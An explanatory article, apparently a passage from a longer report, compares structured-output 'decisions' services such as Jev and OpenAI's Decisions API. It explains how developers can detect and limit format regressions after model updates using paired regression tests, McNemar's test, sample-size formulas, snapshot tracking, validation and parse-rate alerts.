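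*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) says that RLHF optimises a model for "writeups and chat responses that human raters prefer", which software then has to parse and check. TypeSafe instead trained Jev to give answers with accurate probabilities, so an answer that Jev rates at 90% should be right about nine times in ten.

A worked example in Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explanatory page about the model, shows the difference. A customer complains that a payment has failed for the third time in a week and that two contractors need their money by Friday. Jevals put four questions about this message to Jev and to Gemini 3.8 Flash, an ordinary chat model:

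| Question | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle it? | Billing, with a reason in brackets | billing, 0.97 |
| Does it need a reply today? | Yes, with a reason in brackets | yes, 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Frustrated | Frustrated, 0.66 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | No | no, 0.93 |

Both models gave the same four answers. Gemini wrote them as a Markdown list with bold labels, which a support worker could read at a glance but a program would have to parse. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because the prompt specified a brief answer but not JSON. With an enforced schema, it could also have returned plain values.

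Goedecke (2026) argues in *Jev means structured output is interesting again* that developers can get most of Jev's benefits from an ordinary language model. Their software writes the reply up to the point where the answer belongs, then has the model generate a single token from the permitted choices. Goedecke still expects Jev to have an advantage over these improvised versions because it was trained specifically for structured output.

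Goedecke also objects to Almeida's claim that Jev can't hallucinate. Jev can't give an answer outside the list, but it could still fail silently by choosing "red" as the color of the sky if that is one of the options. Jev's probabilities give the program some protection. In the support example, the program could act on the billing answer at 0.97 and ask a person to check the frustration rating at 0.66. This protection depends on the probabilities being accurate, since the program would also act on a wrong answer rated at 0.97.

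A model of this kind also cannot work through a problem before answering. Goedecke expects this to limit Jev to roughly the performance of models that don't reason, which fits the earlier experiments in which GPT-4o's accuracy collapsed when its schema had only an answer field. The limitation would matter a great deal for mathematics but probably little for sorting support requests.

Within weeks, OpenAI followed with *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), which announced the October 22 general release of a service for questions with a limited set of answers. The service uses the model GPT-6 Luna and responds up to ten times faster than Luna does through OpenAI's usual interface. OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, describes using it to check a condition, select from fixed options or score something against a rubric.

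Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, found the design of OpenAI's service very similar to Jev's, with the same three types of question. OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens and TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents, and neither charges for output. When Willison sent OpenAI's service a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether it contained any mammals, the service returned a short JSON object giving the probability as 0.0, with no greeting, code fence or extra information about pelicans.

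The public evidence so far on how well the service works comes largely from customers that OpenAI chose to quote. The file-storage company Box tested it on 30 insurance certificates and reported the same accuracy as with OpenAI's usual interface, at about five times the speed, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A test this small could miss a difference in accuracy of several percentage points. Box sends low-confidence cases to human reviewers.

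Other companies have adopted the same division. Lane (2026), in *Consistent But Wrong*, describes a wave of similar services after Jev. SubQ, another vendor, tells developers in its *Structured outputs* documentation to use a separate decisions service for yes-or-no questions, categories and ratings. A developer who chooses such a service tells the company that a program will read the answer, as OpenAI's "interactive" setting would have done in 2024.

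These products are only weak evidence that preference training caused the original problem. Almeida has a commercial reason to stress the contrast with RLHF, and TypeSafe changed the model's architecture, training, output and method of generation at the same time. Any of these changes could explain Jev's advantages, and the fixed list of answers alone would keep out greetings and code fences.

Decisions services also can't replace a chat model where the output is open-ended. One could judge whether a function handles leap years correctly, but it couldn't write the function, because no developer can list every possible program in advance.

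## Regression tests: detecting a format change and limiting the damage

Developers rarely learn how a company has changed its model, but they can use a regression test to measure whether a new version's replies still work in their own software. A regression test is a fixed set of inputs, rerun after every change to check that nothing has stopped working. The 2023 comparison of GPT-4's March and June versions is a good template because it scored the programs both with and without the extra text.

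### Running the test

The test set should consist of real requests from the software's logs, including their standing instructions, tool descriptions and earlier conversation. The invented fields Ronacher described appeared only in long editing sessions, so a test set of short requests with no earlier conversation would have missed them.

Each kind of request also needs its own score, because an overall score doesn't show which kind got worse. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) studied prompts that ask OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to detect toxic comments. In one dataset, 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong after an update were about toxic discussions, although these made up only 42.5% of the data.

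The developer then sends every prompt to the old and new snapshots on the same day, with the same settings, and stores the raw replies before any code cleans them up. Each record should include the exact prompt, the model name, the settings and the reason the model stopped writing, which shows whether the reply hit the token limit. The developer can still examine stored replies after a model is shut down. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 on March 26, 2026, and scheduled the June snapshot's shutdown for October 23, according to its *Deprecations* page, so outside researchers can no longer rerun the well-known comparison of the two.

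Old and new models can no longer always be tested at identical settings. OpenAI's *Changelog* says that GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the company's newest API version returns an error if a request sets any temperature. A developer whose old model runs at temperature zero can run it again at its default temperature to see how much of any difference comes from the setting.

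The next step is to score the raw replies for their parse rate and usable-output rate. An extractor also pulls out the code or data for a separate test, and the pass rate after extraction gives an estimate of task accuracy. The combination of changes suggests what went wrong:

| Parse rate | Pass rate after extraction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady or rising | A format regression |
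| Falls | Falls | A loss of ability or an altered prompt |
| Steady | Falls | More silent failures, which the parser can't detect |
| Rises | Falls | A stricter format that costs accuracy |

GPT-4 in June 2023 fits the first row. A result in the second row can also be the result of a faulty extractor, because one that picks the wrong code block will make a model that codes well look like it codes badly. Reading a few of the failures will usually show whether the model or the extractor is at fault.

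### A paired test on 200 prompts

Suppose a developer sends 200 prompts to both versions (the numbers are invented). The old version gives 190 usable replies and the new one gives 170:

| | New reply usable | New reply unusable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reply usable | 166 | 24 | 190 |
| Old reply unusable | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The versions agree on 172 prompts, which therefore provide no evidence about which version is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 28 prompts where the result changed. With b newly broken replies and c newly fixed ones, the statistic is:

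    (b − c)² / (b + c)  =  (24 − 4)² / (24 + 4)  =  400 / 28  ≈  14.3

If the update were equally likely to break a reply or fix one, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests and reach 14.3 in about one test in 6,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* also uses the ratio b/c, which is 6 here, meaning the update broke six replies for every one it fixed.

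The formula is an approximation that works badly when few replies change. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version that treats each changed reply as a coin toss. The chance of getting at least 24 heads in 28 tosses is about one in 11,000. Their version is more sensitive to deterioration because it is one-sided, meaning it tests for nothing else.

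Some replies will change even if the model doesn't. Kübler and colleagues reran an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of its results switched between right and wrong. When they moved it to different hardware, 2.7% switched. At those rates, about three to five replies would change in a test of 200 prompts, far fewer than 28. A developer can measure this background rate by running the old version twice.

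The number of changed replies can't show by itself whether a model got worse, because accuracy falls only when changes break more results than they fix. One compressed version of a Llama model changed 8.7% of results with no loss of accuracy, while another compressed version of the same model changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 percentage points.

The developer can run the extractor on the 24 newly broken replies to find out whether the problem is formatting. If 22 of them then pass, the model can still do the task. The developer can also easily read all 24, which may reveal the fault faster than any statistic.

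McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent, so 200 prompts made from five templates provide less evidence than 200 independent prompts would. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined nine comparisons between neighbouring models on a leaderboard with 12,032 questions. Four of the gaps between models were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably, and this rose to six after Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

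Testing many kinds of request separately raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Kübler and colleagues' "max drop" test accounts for this by comparing the largest drop in any group with the largest drop that chance would produce among that many groups. It suits format regressions because they may affect only one kind of request, such as requests for JSON.

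### How many prompts a test needs

The required number of prompts depends on the size of the drop and on how many replies change. Kotawala gives a standard formula, which for a paired test of usable output becomes:

    N  ≈  7.85 · (f − d²) / d²

Here d is the fall in the usable-output rate and f is the share of prompts whose result changes in either direction. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. If the update also fixes 1% of replies, the formula gives these sizes:

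| Fall in usable-output rate | Newly broken replies | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 11% | about 90 |
| 5 points | 6% | about 210 |
| 2 points | 3% | about 780 |
| 1 point | 2% | about 2,350 |

A set of 200 prompts is therefore enough to detect a serious regression but will often miss a small one. Using different prompts for each version would make small regressions even harder to detect. In 40 comparisons from another leaderboard, Kotawala found that the usual unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

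Ready-made calculators can underestimate the number of prompts a test needs. For a comparison between models with accuracies of 65% and 60%, Kotawala calculated that a paired test needs 1,028 prompts. Three common formulas and tools give 515 if the user makes the obvious adjustment for pairing.

A developer may instead want to know whether one model fails rarely enough to use. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n replies would be 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. A developer who sees no failures in about 300 replies can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If one reply fails, the developer needs 473 replies in total to reach the same conclusion. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies with no failures.

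These figures hold only if the test prompts are a fair sample of the software's real requests. No test can establish that a model follows a format 100% of the time, and even 200 clean replies are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. This is a problem for a rule that Chishti and colleagues use as an illustration, in which a team blocks any update that falls short of 100% on its JSON format. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody has a principled way to set them.

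### Research on negative flips

A negative flip is an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of questions the old model answered correctly that the new model gets wrong. If we count usable replies instead of correct answers, the rate in the worked example is 24/190, or 12.6%.

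Negative flips are common even when a model improves overall. Ma and colleagues compared five GPT-3.5 models in pairs, treating each pair as a possible update, and 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% still caused at least one negative flip. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% for some updates and tasks, and more flips where the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Training an adapter, a small add-on to the new model, reduced the rate but requires access to the model's weights.

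Ma and colleagues list `text-davinci-002` as a fine-tuned model and its successor, `text-davinci-003`, as one trained on human preferences with RLHF. The update lowered accuracy at classifying comments by an average of 16.8 percentage points on discussions from the programming site GitHub, and raised it by 11.8 points on general online comments. Ma and colleagues suspect that the new training method caused these shifts, but they didn't test this. They also didn't measure whether a program could read the model's replies.

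Most research on negative flips would miss a format regression because it cleans up the replies before scoring them. For instance, Sheng and Lu extract the function from each reply before running it. Kübler and colleagues dropped a maths benchmark for Llama 3.3 70B because even the unmodified model scored close to zero, which they attributed to a parsing mismatch. That was reasonable in a study of compressed models, but a developer whose parser rejected nearly every reply would have found the fault that a format test is meant to catch.

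The studies also conflict on which prompts to keep. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose result is unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times with some randomness, and 5,604 of 12,032 questions gave the same result every time. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the questions whose results changed in two compressed versions of the model.

Removing prompts with stable results is risky for a format test. A compressed model is a slightly noisier copy of the original, but a new version can behave differently. Ma and colleagues found that 63.8% of regressions involved inputs on which the model gave the same answer in 20 repeated runs. None of GPT-4's correct programs in March 2023 failed because of extra text, so a developer who had removed such prompts could have lost many that the June version broke.

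*Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out a weakness in counting flips from single runs. A reply may break once by chance, and a prompt that still gets a working reply may now fail much more often. Running each prompt several times on each version helps with both problems. The developer should then compare each prompt's average, because treating five runs of one prompt as five separate prompts would exaggerate the evidence.

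### Why small failure rates matter in long jobs

Even a 1% failure rate adds up when a job needs many replies. If each reply works 99% of the time and failures are independent, a job that needs 20 replies finishes without a failure about 82% of the time (0.99^20). To raise that to 95%, each reply would have to work 99.74% of the time.

Jobs of this size are common in business software. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a search tool for company databases that averages 33 model calls per question. If all 33 calls had to succeed and each succeeded 99% of the time, 28% of questions would fail.

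Retries work well for random faults. If a step fails at random 1% of the time, one retry reduces its failure rate to 0.01%, and the 20-step job then succeeds 99.8% of the time. But if the model always fences its reply to a certain prompt, it will fence the second and third replies too. This is why three attempts didn't help the Redis memory server mentioned earlier.

A developer can't tell from a single run whether failures occur at random or always on the same prompts. Suppose 10% of first attempts fail. If every prompt has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, allowing three attempts reduces the failure rate to 0.1%. If a tenth of the prompts always fail, retrying leaves the rate at 10%. To find out which is happening, the developer can resend each failed prompt several times without changing it.

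Sending the parser's error message with the retry may correct the format, as it eventually did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the August 2026 test. But the program then pays for a second reply every time, and a dashboard that counts only final results won't show the initial failures. The parse rate should therefore be based on first attempts.

Researchers can reduce negative flips by having several new models vote on each answer, though *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) reports that adding more models soon stops helping. Voting averages out the randomness of training but doesn't remove systematic differences between the old model and the new ones.

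### Narrowing down the cause

When usable output falls, the cause may be the model, the prompt template, the serving software or the parser. The serving software is everything the company runs around the model, such as the code that routes requests and picks tokens. Stored replies and prompts let a developer check these one at a time, starting with the cheapest:

| What to run | What changed if this now fails |
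|---|---|
| The old stored replies through the current parser | The parser |
| The original prompts on the old snapshot | The serving software |
| The current prompts on the old snapshot | The prompt template |
| The original prompts on the new snapshot | The model or the software that serves it |

The developer should use the original parser for the last three checks. The first check needs no model calls, and the next two are possible only while the old snapshot is available. The last check can't show whether the model or the serving software changed, let alone which stage of training caused the change.

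Serving software can cause large failures. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025, whose effects included misrouted requests and unexpected foreign characters in the output. The misrouting affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although the model's name hadn't changed. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a compressed Llama 3.3 70B fell from 57% to 18%. The drop was much smaller in a spot check of the same model with different serving software, which suggested a bug in the first program rather than the model.

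According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company keeps the weights fixed for each model ID but can change the software around them. It calls such a change the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave differently. This is consistent with Fan's explanation for the sudden fall in Claude Sonnet 4.6's score with a long JSON schema, but doesn't confirm it.

Asking the hosting company about a change may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted some companies about changes they had detected, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

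### Snapshots and their retirement dates

A developer's first defence is to request a fixed snapshot, so that the model doesn't change without warning. A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to one. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic's model IDs have had no date, but each still refers to one fixed snapshot. Some undated names for its earlier models point to the most recent snapshot. OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows the model in ChatGPT, and the company updated it at least four times between late June and late November 2026. Google's model documentation describes similar "latest" names, which switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email.

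Fixed snapshots only postpone the change, because companies retire them:

| Type of model | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialized variants | 3 months | GPT-5.3 Codex: October 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Sometimes only 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: November 5, 2026 to February 1, 2027 |
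| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027 |
| Google, previews | 2 weeks | none listed |

These minimums aren't completely reliable. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. Its policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to developers leaving GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to test again to follow the new recommendation.

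It therefore makes sense to run the regression test whenever a likely replacement comes out, without waiting for a retirement notice. OpenAI includes the shutdown date in the model information that a program can request, so a team can set an automatic reminder.

When Tursio had to move off GPT-4-32k, its original prompts, which had passed every test on that model, passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.5 sometimes used the wrong output format or added messages such as "could not find ..", which the software couldn't interpret. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and no longer inferred rules that the prompts had left unstated.

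Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts with explicit format rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. This is good evidence that the original prompts were the problem, but weaker evidence that the new ones will work on other requests, because the team keeps revising the prompts until all the tests pass. They don't report how many regression tests they ran. Keeping some prompts out of the revision would give a fairer result.

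A model's behaviour can change even when its name doesn't. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI corrected a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images but kept the models' names. It advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

### Extracting and validating replies

Tolerant extraction is the quickest repair for a format regression, and it has some of the best experimental support. It would have fixed 30 of GPT-4's 50 programs in June 2023. However, it fixed only about half of the fenced replies in the August 2026 JSON test, and it often fails on Markdown files that contain their own code fences.

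An extractor can also hide drift that a developer needs to know about. If the share of fenced replies rises from 2% to 60%, an extractor that removes fences without recording it will keep working and nobody will notice. The model may later add a second code block, and the extractor will then choose the wrong one without raising an error. To prevent this, the extractor should try to parse the raw reply first and record whether that worked. If it didn't, the extractor can remove a single fence around the whole reply and record that too. A reply with two possible payloads should count as a failure, because the extractor has no reliable way to choose between them.

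The next defence is to validate the payload before using it. Pawar separates three kinds of error that need different responses. A program can often repair a syntax error, such as a stray fence, without calling the model again. A schema error, such as seven items where the limit is five, may justify a retry. An error of meaning can pass both checks. Pawar's model gave an end date of December 31, 2024 for a job the résumé described as current, and only comparing the output with the résumé could reveal the mistake.

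Validating code means parsing the program, checking that it defines the expected function and running tests on it in an isolated environment. The benchmarks described earlier show that tests can detect wrong programs, but tests detect only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Schema enforcement can prevent many errors in data, but the data still needs the same checks on meaning.

### Staged rollout and alerts

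A test set never covers every real request, so a careful team sends a small share of live traffic to the new version first and increases that share only if the parse rate doesn't fall. If it does fall, the team can return to the old version, unless the company has retired it. This is standard practice for ordinary software, but none of the studies cited here measured how well it limits format regressions. The closest work is by Chishti and colleagues, who propose blocking updates that fail a set of tests but tried this only by hand, on 25 prompts.

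Sheng and Lu explored a finer-grained version, in which the software sends only risky requests back to the old model. They tested several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence in its answer and how differently the two models rated the same text. None worked best across all tasks and updates. Their demonstration used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and needed token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide. For format problems, the program can follow a simpler rule and send a request to the old model whenever the new model's reply fails to parse.

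The last defence is an alert on the parse rate of raw first replies. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that ordinary error monitoring often misses silent model updates, which can take from a day to several weeks to discover. It recommends tracking output features such as length. Tracking length might have helped in 2023, when GPT-4's average programming reply grew by almost a quarter, but the parse rate measures the problem directly.

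Suppose a program handles 500 requests a day and the parser normally rejects 2% of the raw replies, about ten a day. An alert set at 20 rejections a day would go off by chance roughly once a year. If the rejection rate rose to 5%, the alert would have a nearly 90% chance of going off on the first day. If the rate rose only to 3%, the alert would typically take about a week to go off.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends combining such monitoring with fixed snapshots, automatic format checks and a few "canary" prompts chosen to reveal changes in the model's behavior. The advice is sensible, but the paper offers it as guidance, not as an experimental result. A program with little traffic would benefit most from the canaries because it could run them daily instead of waiting for enough real requests to fail.
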